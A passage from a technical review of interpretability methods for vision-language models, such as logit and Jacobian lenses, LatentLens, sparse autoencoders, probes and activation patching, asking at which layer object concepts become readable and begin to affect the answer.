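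The question also changed how strongly the image tokens represented the shapes' properties. Song and colleagues calculated an average direction for each colour and each shape and measured how far the image tokens pointed along it. An instruction to focus on shape increased the component along the correct shape direction and affected colour much less, and an instruction to focus on colour did the reverse. For questions about position, the effect began in late layers, several layers after the probe could identify the relevant object. The model appears to use these signals, because adding the direction that marks an object as relevant changed the answer to about 60% of counting questions and nearly all other questions, more often than adding a random direction of the same length.

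Song and colleagues worked mainly with colours, simple shapes and relevance, so it is an open question whether a prompt about dogs makes "dog" decodable at an earlier layer. The prompt could plausibly strengthen a signal the encoder has already supplied. In models where text can precede the image, a report of the onset layer at the image tokens is therefore incomplete unless it includes the preceding text.

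## Reading a category name from image patches at each layer

The logit lens uses the directions by which a model's final step scores classes or words, whereas a probe learns its own directions from labelled photographs. Applied to images, the logit lens can assign a name to every patch at every layer. Veikherman and colleagues trace the method to a 2020 post by nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who was studying language models.

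### Running the final step early

Let h be the vector of one patch after some layer. At the end of the network, the model rescales its last vector and multiplies it by an output matrix W to get its scores. The lens does the same with h and skips the layers in between:

z = W · norm(h)

In an ImageNet classifier, z holds one score for each of the thousand classes, and in a language model it holds one for each vocabulary entry. Sorting the scores gives every name a rank, and the patch "reads as" the name with rank 1.

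The lens has no weights to fit, so it can't learn chance patterns in a training set as a probe can. If "dog" ranks first, the information is already in the format that the output step uses. If it ranks lower, the information may still be present in another format.

There is also little reason to expect in advance that applying W to a patch will work. A classifier usually learns W on the class token and a language model learns it on text, so training never directly rewards either model for making its patches readable through W. In a language model, W is also trained to predict the next word, which may not name what is in the picture. *LatentLens* gives the example of an image containing the printed word "couch", for which the logit lens returned "potato".

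### Patch labels in an image classifier

Joseph, working with Neel Nanda, published an early demonstration on a vision transformer trained to sort photographs into ImageNet classes. Joseph fed every patch into the classification step as though it were the class token. In a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet, this step labelled the final-layer patches over the cat as cat and those over the toilet as toilet. The labels formed a rough segmentation of the scene, although the network had only learned to give one label to a whole image. It also made odd errors, such as labelling the centre of a green apple as a bagel.

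The layer-by-layer version produced the late onset described earlier, with "dog" appearing before block 9 and "cat" only before block 10. Because the residual stream is a sum, multiplying each layer's contribution by W separately shows which classes' scores that layer raises. By this measure, the network began to make a coarser distinction slightly earlier, separating tabby cat and collie from banana at the eighth layer. These results come from single pictures, so the layer numbers are illustrations rather than estimates.

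A commenter on the post was surprised at how badly the lens did in early layers. Joseph replied that the layers might not share the same basis, in which case the readouts could be misleading, and suggested checking them with a tuned lens. Different bases would mean that an early layer writes "cat" along one direction and the output step looks for it along another. A tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues proposed for language models in 2023, adds a learned translation for each layer:

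z = W · norm(A h + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b, which are the same for every input. Researchers usually fit them so that the early readout matches the model's final output. As with a probe, the readout can then show a category before the network has computed it. For example, if striped fur at layer 4 usually leads to "cat" at layer 12, the translation can learn to turn striped fur into "cat" at layer 4.

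Vilas and colleagues had applied the plain lens more systematically in 2023, to several vision transformers and five photographs from each class of an ImageNet subset. They scored each patch by where the correct class came in the ranking:

score = 1 − (number of classes ranked above the correct one) / (number of classes)

A score of 1 means the correct class ranked first, and random ranking would average about 0.5. The mean score rose over the blocks in every network. In the last block, the correct class ranked first for 52% to 90% of patches. The highest figure came from a network with only 100 classes.

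Vilas and colleagues report that alignment with the correct class starts in early stages, while Joseph sees "cat" appear late. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from their different measures. With a thousand classes, a patch can score 0.9 while a hundred wrong classes still rank above the right one, so a mean score can climb for many layers before the top label changes. Like a probe's onset layer, a lens's onset layer depends on the threshold.

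The category could be read earlier and more strongly from patches that showed the object than from patches that showed the background, but both kinds scored high in the deeper blocks. To find out how much each kind depended on the other, Vilas and colleagues deleted one from the input and read the remaining patches in the last block. Deleting the background patches lowered the share of object patches that ranked the correct class first from 71.9% to 44.7%, and deleting the object patches lowered the share of background patches that did so from 56.2% to 38.7%.

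The last figure is a reason for caution about patch labels in general, because more than a third of the background patches were labelled with the right class out of a thousand even though all the object's patches had been removed from the input. Scenery must explain some of this, since certain animals usually appear on grass or in water. The deletion may also have left a clue, because the missing patches leave a hole in the shape of the object. Blocking the patches' attention to the class token didn't change the share labelled correctly, so they don't need to copy the label from it.

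CLIP's text encoder can turn any phrase into a vector for comparison with an image, so CLIP has no fixed list of classes. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) used this to break down CLIP's image representation into contributions from its components. In Joseph's summary, splitting the representation by location gave segmentation masks that outperformed earlier methods without training on segmentation. They also replaced components' outputs with average values to see which layers most directly affected the final representation. They found attention heads that specialised in colours, shapes or locations.

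The logit lens reads the running total at a given layer, whereas their decomposition measures what a component adds directly to the final result. An early layer might detect ears, which a later layer uses to detect dogs, but add almost nothing directly to the final vector. A layer with a small direct effect may therefore still be essential for detecting parts.

### Removing the object's tokens in LLaVA

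Joseph's segmentation came from a classifier, and it was unclear whether the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA would also keep information about an object at the object's location. Some vision transformers store information about the whole image in register tokens, a few background patches with unusually large vectors, and LLaVA's language model might rely mainly on those instead.

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Clement Neo and colleagues tested this by removing image tokens from the language model's input. They chose photographs with fewer than four labelled objects, in which the target object appeared only once and covered about 2 to 4% of the picture. They also made a copy of each photograph with the target hidden under noise, and kept only cases where the model named the target in the original but not in the copy. This excluded objects the model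 could guess from the scene and left 4,318 photographs.

To remove a token, they replaced it with the average of the image tokens from 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Zeros would have been simpler, but the average keeps the vector close to the size that the language model expects. They then asked the model for a description, for a yes or no on whether the object was present, or, for 100 hand-picked images, for the answer to a question such as "What is on the bed?" For LLaVA-1.5, these shares of initially correct answers became wrong:

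| Tokens replaced (average number) | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the object (12.6) | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Object and two rings of neighbours (60) | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| Register tokens (3.1) | 5.1% | 0% | 3.3% |

The object's own tokens evidently don't hold all the information about it. After they were removed, the object still appeared in two thirds of the model's descriptions, and the selection of photographs makes it unlikely that the model inferred it from the scene. The encoder had probably spread information about the object to the surrounding patches through attention, though some adjacent patches may also show the object's edge. Removing one ring of neighbouring tokens as well more than doubled the effect, and removing a second ring added much less, so the spread seems to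 be mostly local.

Removing the object's region did more damage than removing a comparable number of tokens chosen at random, or those a gradient-based method ranked as most important for the answer. LLaVA-Phi, a related model with a different language model, depended on the region even more. Removing the object and its adjacent tokens spoiled between 83% and 96% of its answers. Removing register tokens had little effect in either model, but each image had only about three, so the comparison isn't quite even.

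Removing image tokens can't show what form their information takes. The tokens over a dog might already encode "dog", or they might encode fur, colour and outline, from which the language model infers the category. Neo and colleagues therefore applied the logit lens at each layer of LLaVA-1.5. The image tokens moved towards words describing the picture through the layers, even though nothing in the training explicitly required it. The researchers also blocked attention between tokens and found that the end of the prompt draws information from the object's tokens in the middle to late layers.

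Veikherman and colleagues sampled five image tokens from inside the bounding box of a plate in a LLaVA model and read the top word at every layer. The words were uninformative in the early layers. From the middle layers on, they were "plate", "white" and "round".

The word "plate" became readable at about the same depth as "white" and "round". If the language model were working out the object from simpler properties, those properties should have become readable first, so this looks more like a change in the format of the information than the construction of a category. Three objects are too few to be conclusive, but linear probes find ImageNet categories in the image tokens throughout LLaVA-NeXT's language model, which also suggests that the word, rather than the category, emerges in the middle layers.

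### Names hidden under common words

The logit lens can miss a name that is there, even in late layers, where it should work best. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) describes image patches that read as a comma, "a" or "in" at layers 26 to 28 of the language model. After the researchers removed a component common to text in general from the patches' vectors, the patches read as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

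Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, measured how large this effect can be. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL 128 photographs from THINGS, a collection of object pictures, without any question. There were four photographs of each of 32 objects. They averaged the image tokens and looked for the object's name among the ten highest-ranked vocabulary entries. At layer 32 of the language model, the name appeared for one photograph (0.8%). After they subtracted the average vector for ordinary photographs, it appeared for 69.5%. The large shared component had been producing words such as "photo" and "image" for almost every picture.

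Subtracting the average doesn't always help. It lowered the success rate from 6.3% to 1.6% when Huang and Wang read each image token separately and kept each word's best score.

Their lens differs from the plain one in another way. A vision encoder inside a model like Qwen3-VL has no vocabulary, and its vectors may not even have the same length as the language model's, so W can't be applied to them directly. Huang and Wang used a Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues developed for language models in 2026. It asks how a small change in the vector at one layer would change the language model's final vectors at the text positions. For each layer, Huang and Wang averaged the answer over many examples of pictures with questions, which gives a matrix J. The readout is then

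z = W · norm(J (h − μ))

where μ is the average vector for ordinary photographs at that layer. They made one set of matrices for the encoder and another for the language model. Both sets lead to the same vocabulary, so the two stacks can be compared on one scale.

Object names became easier to read towards the end of the encoder and stayed about as readable through the connector. Readability dropped at the start of the language model, then rose in its later layers to a higher level than in the encoder. Both the median rank of the object's name and Pass@10, the share of photographs with the name in the top ten, showed this pattern.

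A temporary change of format seems the best explanation for the drop. The category was most likely still present in the layers where its name was hard to read, so readability is probably a poor measure of how much the model has recognised. Almost everything in the image tokens comes from the encoder through the connector. Qwen3-VL's side entrances add encoder features in the first three layers, but the model's answers didn't depend on them in the colour experiment described earlier. Distance from the output can't explain the drop, since the encoder is farther away and its names were easier to read.

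Maps that label each patch suggest some refinement inside the encoder. In a picture of a desk, the patches over a plant pot matched "cup" best at encoder layer 18 and "plant" best at layer 25. Many patches at layer 18 matched no candidate word well enough to receive a label, and fewer were unlabeled at layer 25. Like Joseph's cat example, this comes from one picture, and here the labels came from a short list of words chosen for the scene.

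The pattern held only partly in other models. Huang and Wang repeated the test on nine models from the Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3 families, and in most of them the names became much more readable in the later part of the language model. The names were hard to read at every depth in the small DeepSeek-VL2, and in the largest one readability improved and then fell sharply in the last few layers. Huang and Wang call the layers where readability improves a "workspace", after a theory of consciousness in which selected information becomes available to many processes at once. They set the workspace's boundaries by hand, partly from the readout curves themselves, so readability is expected to rise inside it.

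A Jacobian lens can also read out a concept before the network has formed it, because its matrix J summarises what later layers do, on average, with the vector it reads. If an encoder layer has detected wheels and handlebars, and later layers combine them into "bicycle", the matrix for that layer can map the wheels to "bicycle" before any bicycle feature exists. An early readout may therefore mean that the network has recognised the object, or only that it has detected parts that usually lead later layers to recognise it.

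Huang and Wang's bicycle example has some of this mixture. They searched for a small set of words whose directions, added together, best reproduced what was specific to the model's internal state for a bicycle. The first fifteen words included "bicycle", "bike" and "road". Larger sets added "riders" and "handle", then "gravel" and "fork". Names for the whole, its parts and its usual surroundings all helped to describe the same state. The search doesn't show which of these the model computed first, or whether it derived the whole from the parts.

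The directions do affect the model's answers. Given a picture of the Canadian flag and asked for the country's capital, the model answered "Ottawa". When Huang and Wang replaced the part of its state that lay along the directions for Canada and Australia with the corresponding part from a run on the Australian flag, it answered "Canberra". Swapping along five directions per country redirected nearly every answer of this kind, while swapping along only the directions for the countries' names worked much less well. A concept in this model therefore includes more than its name, and a lens that detects only the name will understate it.

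### Comparing image tokens with words in context

In *LatentLens*, Benno Krojer and colleagues question whether image tokens should be compared with the output matrix. The matrix holds one fixed vector per vocabulary entry, but inside a language model the vector for "bank" changes from layer to layer and depends on whether the text is about a river or a loan. They therefore ran about three million short picture descriptions through the language model and stored the vectors for the words at eight layers. To read an image token, they find the stored vectors that point in the most similar direction and return the words with the descriptions they came from. For example, a patch on a tower matched "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

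The method was tested on nine models, built by joining each of three image encoders to each of three language models and training only the connector between them. For each readout, GPT-5 was given the picture with the patch marked and asked to assess whether any of the top five words fitted. Its assessments agreed substantially with human judgements on 1,020 cases.

With the logit lens, less than a quarter of image tokens were interpretable in the early layers of each of the nine models. That share rose to 60–80% in the late layers of the models built on the language model OLMo. With LatentLens, it stayed between 60 and 85% at every layer, including the input, in almost all of the models. A tuned lens did not improve on the logit lens. This may be because vision-language models like these are not trained on their output at image positions, so the final output there is a poor target for the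 tuned lens to learn to match.

This puts the first readable content before the language model's first layer, rather than in the middle or late layers. At the input, image tokens most resembled text from deeper in the model, often from layer 8 or 16, and they changed little as they passed through. An image token thus seems to enter in roughly the form that a word reaches after several layers. If so, the logit lens can read the content only in the last layers, where vectors are closer to the output format.

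The encoder must have formed most of this content, because the connector converts each patch separately and can't combine an ear from one patch with a nose from another. Replacing the connector with a purely linear one made no substantial difference to the results. Tokens from DINOv2, which was trained without captions, were also interpretable, so the encoder doesn't need captions to produce tokens of this kind. LatentLens can't identify the encoder layer where the content arose, since it only works on vectors that are already in the language model's space.

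The result is also weaker for some finished models. LLaVA-1.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL averaged 55 to 62%, and two models with more than 30 billion parameters averaged only 33 to 35%. LatentLens still did better than the logit lens on all of them.

"Interpretable" is a looser standard than naming the category. GPT-5 accepted words for anything visible in the marked area or elsewhere in the picture, as well as related ideas. A patch on a dog's back could count as interpretable if the word was "dog", "brown", "pet" or "grass". The 60 to 85% is therefore not comparable to Huang and Wang's 69.5%, which required the object's name. Krojer and colleagues also did not test whether the model uses the information LatentLens reads.

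The sentences are more useful than the percentages for studying parts and wholes. A single-word label for a patch can be "goldfinch" or "wing" but not both, while a match with "clocks" in a sentence about a tower names the part and places it in the whole. The image token may hold both, but the similarity score doesn't separate the word's contribution from that of its context. The descriptions also influence the result, since they mostly name objects, and about half of the closest matches were nouns.

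## Whether the image and the word for a concept match from the language model's first layer

*LatentLens* compared image tokens with text vectors from many layers at once. A narrower test compares the image tokens for a dog with the vector for the word "dog" at the same layer. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, found a good match only in the middle to late layers. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, found a good match at layer 1 for many concepts.

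### Describing image tokens with features learned from text

Venhoff and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a layer's vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. If a sparse autoencoder is trained only on text, its dictionary contains the features that the language model uses for text at that layer. It should then easily rebuild image tokens made of the same features from a few dictionary entries.

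The researchers joined a CLIP encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it, a language model with 26 layers, and trained only a linear connector between them. Since the language model never changed, dictionaries that other researchers had already trained on its text remained valid. At each layer, they measured the average error over the N image tokens,

E = (1/N) Σ ‖vᵢ − SAE(vᵢ)‖²

where vᵢ is an image token and SAE(vᵢ) is its reconstruction. They also measured the share of the dictionary that was active for an average token. A low error means little if it takes thousands of features to achieve it, so both numbers should be low.

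For a third measure, they took the three most active features in each image and asked GPT-4o whether any of the features' descriptions strongly matched something in the image. They first removed features that were active on more than 5% of the images, because such features are often uninterpretable. This filter could also remove a correct feature for something common, such as a person.

All three measures converged around layer 18, where the error and the number of active features fell and the descriptions matched the pictures much more often. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the encoder's output is fundamentally misaligned with the language model's early layers.

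Other studies of learned features also suggest that image and text meanings match more in later layers. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) reports that features combining image and text content for "Dog" and "Cat" began to appear around layers 20 to 25. Rajaram and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on image and text inputs in LLaVA-NeXT, and in later layers human raters found more features whose image and text meanings matched. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) adapted text dictionaries to a vision-language model. When the training included image tokens, the dictionary's directions rotated more in early layers, which the study attributes to a gap between the connector's output and the language model's own vectors.

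### Synthesising a picture from a word

Wybitul and colleagues started from the word instead. They used Gemma 3 4B, whose language model has 34 layers. They first extracted a vector for a concept such as "octopus" by giving the model the word alone, recording its vector at the chosen layer, and subtracting the average vector of 100 other words. The subtraction removes what all words have in common.

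They then needed a single vector for an image. From each image token pᵢ they subtracted b, the average token of a plain grey picture, and took a weighted sum:

r = Σ αᵢ (pᵢ − b)

The weights αᵢ are larger for tokens that already point towards the word's vector and for tokens near the centre of the picture. This encourages one central object instead of scattered fragments.

The researchers started with a grey square and adjusted it over 600 steps to increase the cosine similarity between r and the word's vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They built the picture from layers at many resolutions, from 8 by 8 pixels up to 448 by 448, and added random shifts and noise at every step, because adjusting pixels freely would probably have produced meaningless patterns that exploit quirks of the model.

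Finally, they asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the optimisation, what the resulting picture depicted. If GPT-5 answers "octopus", the word's vector must have contained enough visual information to guide the picture towards an octopus.

They did this for over 100 concepts at layers 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. GPT-5 answered ten times per picture, either with a hint ("What animal is in the image?") or without one. At layer 1, it recognised these shares:

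| Category | Concepts tested | With a category hint | Without a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 10 | More than 50% | About 45% |
| Seasons | 4 | 70% | Almost none |
| Activities | 10 | 50% | 15% |
| Celebrations | 6 | 30% | Almost none |

Only animals were reliably recognisable without a hint. Wybitul and colleagues argue that guessing can't explain the results with hints, because most categories have dozens of possible answers. Seasons are an exception, with only four. The 70% for seasons is still well above the 25% expected from random guessing, but it is weaker evidence than the 50% for animals. Famous people, nationalities and tasks such as translating were unrecognisable at almost every layer, with or without hints.

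Even at layer 1, some of the pictures contained the concept's name in writing instead of a drawing of it. The researchers did not count these pictures, but they note that the successes for cities and objects without a hint often involved writing. A picture of the letters "Paris" shows a match between image and text, but that match does not involve recognising a city from its buildings.

At layers 15 and 20, recognition fell sharply in nearly every category that had succeeded at earlier layers. It recovered only partly at layers 25 and 30, where recognition of animals reached roughly 15 to 25% with a hint and 35 to 40% without one. A hint shouldn't make recognition harder, so the difference is probably noise from having only ten animals.

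The match may persist despite the drop, because synthesis can fail when the optimisation gets stuck or when the chosen way of combining image tokens works poorly for a layer. Wybitul and colleagues therefore call their results a lower bound. InternVL 3 8B showed no such drop, but they tested it only on animals.

They also compared the vectors for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. In Gemma's early and late layers, each word was closer to photographs of its own fruit than to those of the other. Between about layers 15 and 22, both words were closer to noise than to either fruit. But when the researchers used only the best-matching token in each photograph, the right fruit still scored higher in those layers, so the match was still present in individual tokens, though averaging them obscured it.

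### How a partial match can look like no match

The two main results can both be true, because they rest on different standards for a match. Reconstruction error depends on the whole image token, while synthesis needs only enough of a shared direction to guide an image towards the concept.

A text dictionary can reconstruct an image token poorly even when the token has a component along the direction for the matching word. Suppose an image token for a dog has length 10, with a component of length 1 along the direction for the word "dog" and the rest at right angles to everything in the dictionary. Even if the dictionary captures the "dog" component perfectly, 99% of the token's squared length remains unexplained. The token's cosine similarity with "dog" is 0.1, about five times the 0.02 that is typical for two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional space. If pictures of cats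 have no component along the "dog" direction, that direction separates the two animals perfectly.

The test with feature descriptions is less vulnerable to this problem because it examines individual features. However, it considers only the three most active ones, so it could miss a weak "dog" feature. Dictionaries trained on text can also fit a multimodal model very badly. *SAE-V* (2025) found that, in Chameleon-7B and Anole-7B, a text-trained autoencoder did worse than a baseline of all zeros.

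Averaging over tokens may make the early match look even worse. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* that about 40% of the image tokens entering the language model carry no information specific to the image. They removed many of these from LLaVA-1.5 without reducing its performance. If the model that Venhoff and colleagues built has similar tokens, its average error includes many tokens that could never have matched a word for something in the picture.

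Fan and colleagues also tested for a match before the first layer by comparing image tokens with the language model's input vectors for words, which don't depend on context. In several LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen models, the correct object names were often among the closest words. This test was easy to pass, because a name counted if it was among the five closest words to any of an image's tokens, and an image can have hundreds of tokens. *LatentLens* made the same kind of comparison but judged each token separately, and its results were less consistent. It found that 34 to 62% of tokens were interpretable in models built on OLMo, but less than 20% in those built on Qwen2.

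Image tokens may also enter the language model in a form that words reach only after several layers, as *LatentLens* suggests. A dictionary for layer 1 would then fit the image tokens poorly, while a dictionary from a middle layer might fit the same tokens well. In that case, the late improvement wouldn't have to mean that the model is still working out what is in the image. Venhoff and colleagues used each layer's own dictionary, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

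Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, give some evidence that the text changes more than the image. In PaliGemma, which has 18 language-model layers, they copied vectors from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. Doing this to the image tokens barely changed the model's output, but doing it to the text tokens changed it drastically. They take this as proof that the image tokens change little or not at all.

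That goes too far, because the late layers may just have little use for the image tokens. The comparison is also uneven, since the model computes its answer from a text position, and overwriting that position is bound to damage the answer. The image tokens' own vectors are more direct evidence, and they stayed very similar from one layer to the next through most of the network. But *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) found that image tokens gradually moved towards the text's part of the space, so they probably do change somewhat.

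Differences in how the models were trained could also explain part of the disagreement. Venhoff and colleagues never trained their language model on images, whereas Gemma 3's language model learned from images and text together. This difference can't explain all of the disagreement, because *LatentLens* found its early matches in unchanged language models too.

On balance, a partial match between image and word at the first layer seems well supported, at least for animals. Image tokens fit the language model's text features more closely in later layers.

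### Why layer 1 is not where "dog" first forms

An image passes through the whole encoder before it reaches layer 1 of the language model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Gemma 3 4B processes 4,096 patches, which the model then pools into 256 image tokens. The pixels that Wybitul and colleagues adjusted could affect layer 1 only through this encoder. Their result shows that the encoder and connector together can produce something close to the word "octopus", but it doesn't show at which encoder layer the octopus became recognisable.

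The word, by contrast, has passed through only one layer at that point. Layer 1 is therefore one of the first places in the language model where the image and the word can be compared, and a match there is better evidence of the format of the encoder's output than of when the concept formed.

### Models without a separate encoder

Models that feed image patches almost directly into the language model allow a better test, because the shared network has to do the visual processing itself. Gemma 4 12B, for example, cuts an image into squares of 48 by 48 pixels and converts each with a single linear projection. At layer 0, an image token therefore has no information about the pixels in neighbouring squares.

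Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, trained linear probes on the average of the image tokens at each layer. They used 40 photographs for each of 31 concepts, so chance was about 3%:

| Model | Separate encoder | Accuracy at layer 0 | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | No | 8.4% | 95.5% (layer 21) |
| EVE | No | 23.5% | 92.6% (layer 23) |
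| Fuyu | No | 9.7% | 91.3% (layer 32) |
| Qwen3-VL | Yes | 94.2% | Not reported |

In Gemma 4 12B, EVE and Fuyu, the categories become decodable inside the shared network. In Qwen3-VL, they are already decodable when the image tokens enter the language model. Consistent with this, the first layers of Gemma 4 12B, EVE and Fuyu arranged images most like DINOv2's layers 0 to 2, whereas the input to Qwen3-VL's language model was most like DINOv2's layer 19.

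The early layers of Gemma 4 12B also seem to process images without using the text. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, placed a matching caption, an unrelated caption or blank space before each image. The image tokens were almost the same with all three up to layer 12, then began to differ. In Inkling-Small, another model without an encoder, the caption began to affect the image tokens slightly at layer 10. These early layers behave much like a separate encoder, even though the text was available to them from the start.

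Layer 10 was the best of Gemma's first 12 layers for image tasks, but it was poor at fine distinctions. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds it scored 53.7%, compared with 92.9% for SigLIP 2 and 94.1% for DINOv2. Harwath and colleagues did not probe later layers on these tasks. Since Ogata and Nakashima found that broader categories were most decodable at layer 21, Gemma may well distinguish breeds better after layer 12.

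Training seems to create this division of labour. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) found that the shallow layers take over visual processing when there is no encoder. In models with an encoder, image tokens need little further processing in those layers.

Ogata and Nakashima also measured how much images and text share directions in Gemma 4 12B. They took the 20 main directions along which the photographs varied and the 20 along which written descriptions of them varied. They computed the mean cosine of the angles between the two sets, which is 0 if the sets are at right angles and 1 if they span the same space. The mean cosine was 0.06 at layer 0, about what random directions would give. It peaked at 0.53 at layer 19 and then declined.

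In this model, images and text therefore become most alike at about the depth where categories are easiest to decode. This supports the view that the layer-1 match in Gemma 3 depends on processing its encoder has already done. However, the overlap measure is coarser than a test of single concepts, because two sets of vectors can vary along the same directions even if pictures of dogs don't line up with the word "dog".

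Recognition doesn't seem to require much overlap between image and text representations, either. Chameleon converts images into discrete codes and processes them in the same network as text. Its categories were most decodable at layer 8, but the overlap never rose above 0.091. Wybitul and colleagues suggest applying their synthesis method to Chameleon, which would show whether single concepts match despite the low overlap.

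## Testing the layer at which a concept starts to affect the answer

A probe can show that a concept is decodable, but not whether the answer depends on it. Later layers may not use the concept's direction, may stop attending to the token position that holds it, or may add so much to the same vector that the earlier content no longer affects the answer.

To find the layer at which a concept starts to affect the answer, researchers change the model's internal values during a run and see whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they copy values from a run on a different image into the current run. In steering, they add a direction that represents a concept. In attention knockout, they block one set of positions from attending to another.

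### Copying a dog into a cat photograph

Activation patching works best with two photographs that differ only in the animal, such as a dog and a cat on the same lawn. The researcher runs the model on both and saves the vectors. They then run the cat photograph again, replace the vector at layer l and position p with the one from the dog photograph, and let the remaining layers continue from there. (The name has nothing to do with image patches.)

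Let D be the output score for "dog" minus the score for "cat". The share of the difference that the copied vector restores is

R(l, p) = (D_patched − D_cat) / (D_dog − D_cat)

R is 0 if the copy has no effect, and 1 if the model now favours "dog" as strongly as it did for the real dog.

The numbers in this example are invented. A 12-layer encoder classifies both photographs from its class token. D is 6 for the dog and −4 for the cat, so the full difference is 10. Copying the class token at layer 6 raises D from −4 to −3, which gives R = (−3 + 4) / 10 = 0.1. Doing the same at other layers, and for all the patches at once, gives these shares:

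| Copied from the dog photograph | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patches | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Class token | 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The answer changes to "dog" when D rises above 0, which here means an R above 0.4.

Copying all the patches at layer 2 is almost the same as showing the model the dog photograph, because the later layers can still work out the animal from colours and edges. The 0.98 at that layer therefore doesn't mean that the encoder already has a dog concept. The upper row shows up to which layer the answer depends on the patches, and the lower row shows when the class token holds enough information to decide it. To find the layer where the patches first encode "dog", which neither row shows, the researcher has to copy something narrower than whole vectors, such as the component along a direction for "dog".

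Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with probes in a 12-layer vision transformer trained first to classify ImageNet photographs and then to count black squares and bars. They used pairs of pictures, such as one with two shapes and a copy with one shape removed. By the middle layers, a probe could predict the count from the class token with about 90% accuracy, but copying that token from one picture in a pair to the other changed the answer only in the final layers.

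In the final layers, probes read the count from the patches over the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches had no effect. In the middle layers, probes were much less accurate, but copying the patch of a shape that was in both pictures could change the answer from 1 to 2. With three shapes, copying one such patch changed the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3, so these patches seem to carry some information about the total but not an exact count.

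Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still adding information from the patches to the class token in the middle layers. If so, the patches of the one-shape picture outweigh a class token copied from the two-shape picture. In a normal run the patches and the class token agree, and the class token's early count might still contribute. So if copying the class token has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information in it. The task was counting, and a concept may start to affect the answer at different layers when a network recognises dogs.

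### A head that changes "tabby cat" to "Border Collie"

Researchers can also copy the output of a single attention head. Each attention step has several heads that run in parallel, and each head has its own weights, which determine the positions it takes information from.

In an ImageNet classifier, Joseph found that replacing the output of attention head 4 in layer 11 at the class token was enough to change the prediction from tabby cat to Border Collie. According to Joseph, this head gathers information from the patches over the cat's ears and face.

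This causal result is precise, but it comes from one image. Joseph lists as an open problem whether the head makes the same decision for other pictures containing both cats and dogs. If this picture contained both animals, the two scores may have started close together, and a small change could have reversed their order.

The result for the ears and face would suggest recognition from parts if the head is collecting ear features, but the head could instead be collecting a finished "cat" signal from the places where that signal is strongest. In Joseph's readout of another photograph, patches already read as "cat" just before block 10. Joseph did not trace the full circuit, which would require following the influence back from feature to feature.

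### Noise or another animal

What patching can find depends on how the two runs differ. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies what happens when a picture conflicts with what the model learned in training. It keeps the picture the same and changes only the prompt, which asks for either what is visible or what is usual. Copying values between the runs can then show where the model selects between the picture and its training, but not where it recognises the object, because the object is the same in both runs.

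Some researchers use noise in place of a second photograph. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for instance, adds enough random noise to all the image tokens in the corrupted run to bring accuracy down to chance, then restores one component at a time to find which ones bring back the right answer. This method works for any image, but the noise removes the lawn, the lighting and the composition along with the dog, and it puts the model in a state that no photograph would produce.

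*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) proposes using matched photographs instead. Its method, NOTICE, uses pairs of dataset images whose labels differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The model must choose between two answers, one of which fits the picture. For the text, NOTICE replaces the answer options with other words that have the same number of tokens.

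The experiments used LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP, an older model whose text network reads the image through separate cross-attention layers. With matched photographs, restoring the feed-forward steps had its main effects in the early and middle layers. With noise, only the last layers stood out. Using noise alone would therefore make the feed-forward steps seem to matter much later than the matched photographs suggest.

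It is harder to establish which account is right. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue for the matched pairs partly because other studies had also found middle layers important, but agreement with expectations isn't independent proof. A better argument is that pairs made by using an image generator to change one element of a photograph gave results very similar to those from the dataset pairs. The dataset pairs are separate photographs with different backgrounds, so they are less closely matched than their labels suggest.

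NOTICE also identified attention heads whose effect was at least two standard deviations above average across all three datasets. In BLIP, one of these heads linked words to the patches showing the object, and another directed attention away from those patches. In LLaVA, the heads that mattered for both image and text mainly reduced attention to a few uninformative patches that otherwise dominate, and none seemed to pick out the object. This fits the idea that LLaVA's encoder does most of the recognition before the language model starts, although these heads are only a small part of the model.

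### From the image to the question to the answer

Attention knockout shows which routes information takes. The researcher sets the comparison score between two positions to minus infinity before the attention step turns the scores into weights. The weight between those positions becomes zero, and the remaining weights increase so that they still add up to 1.

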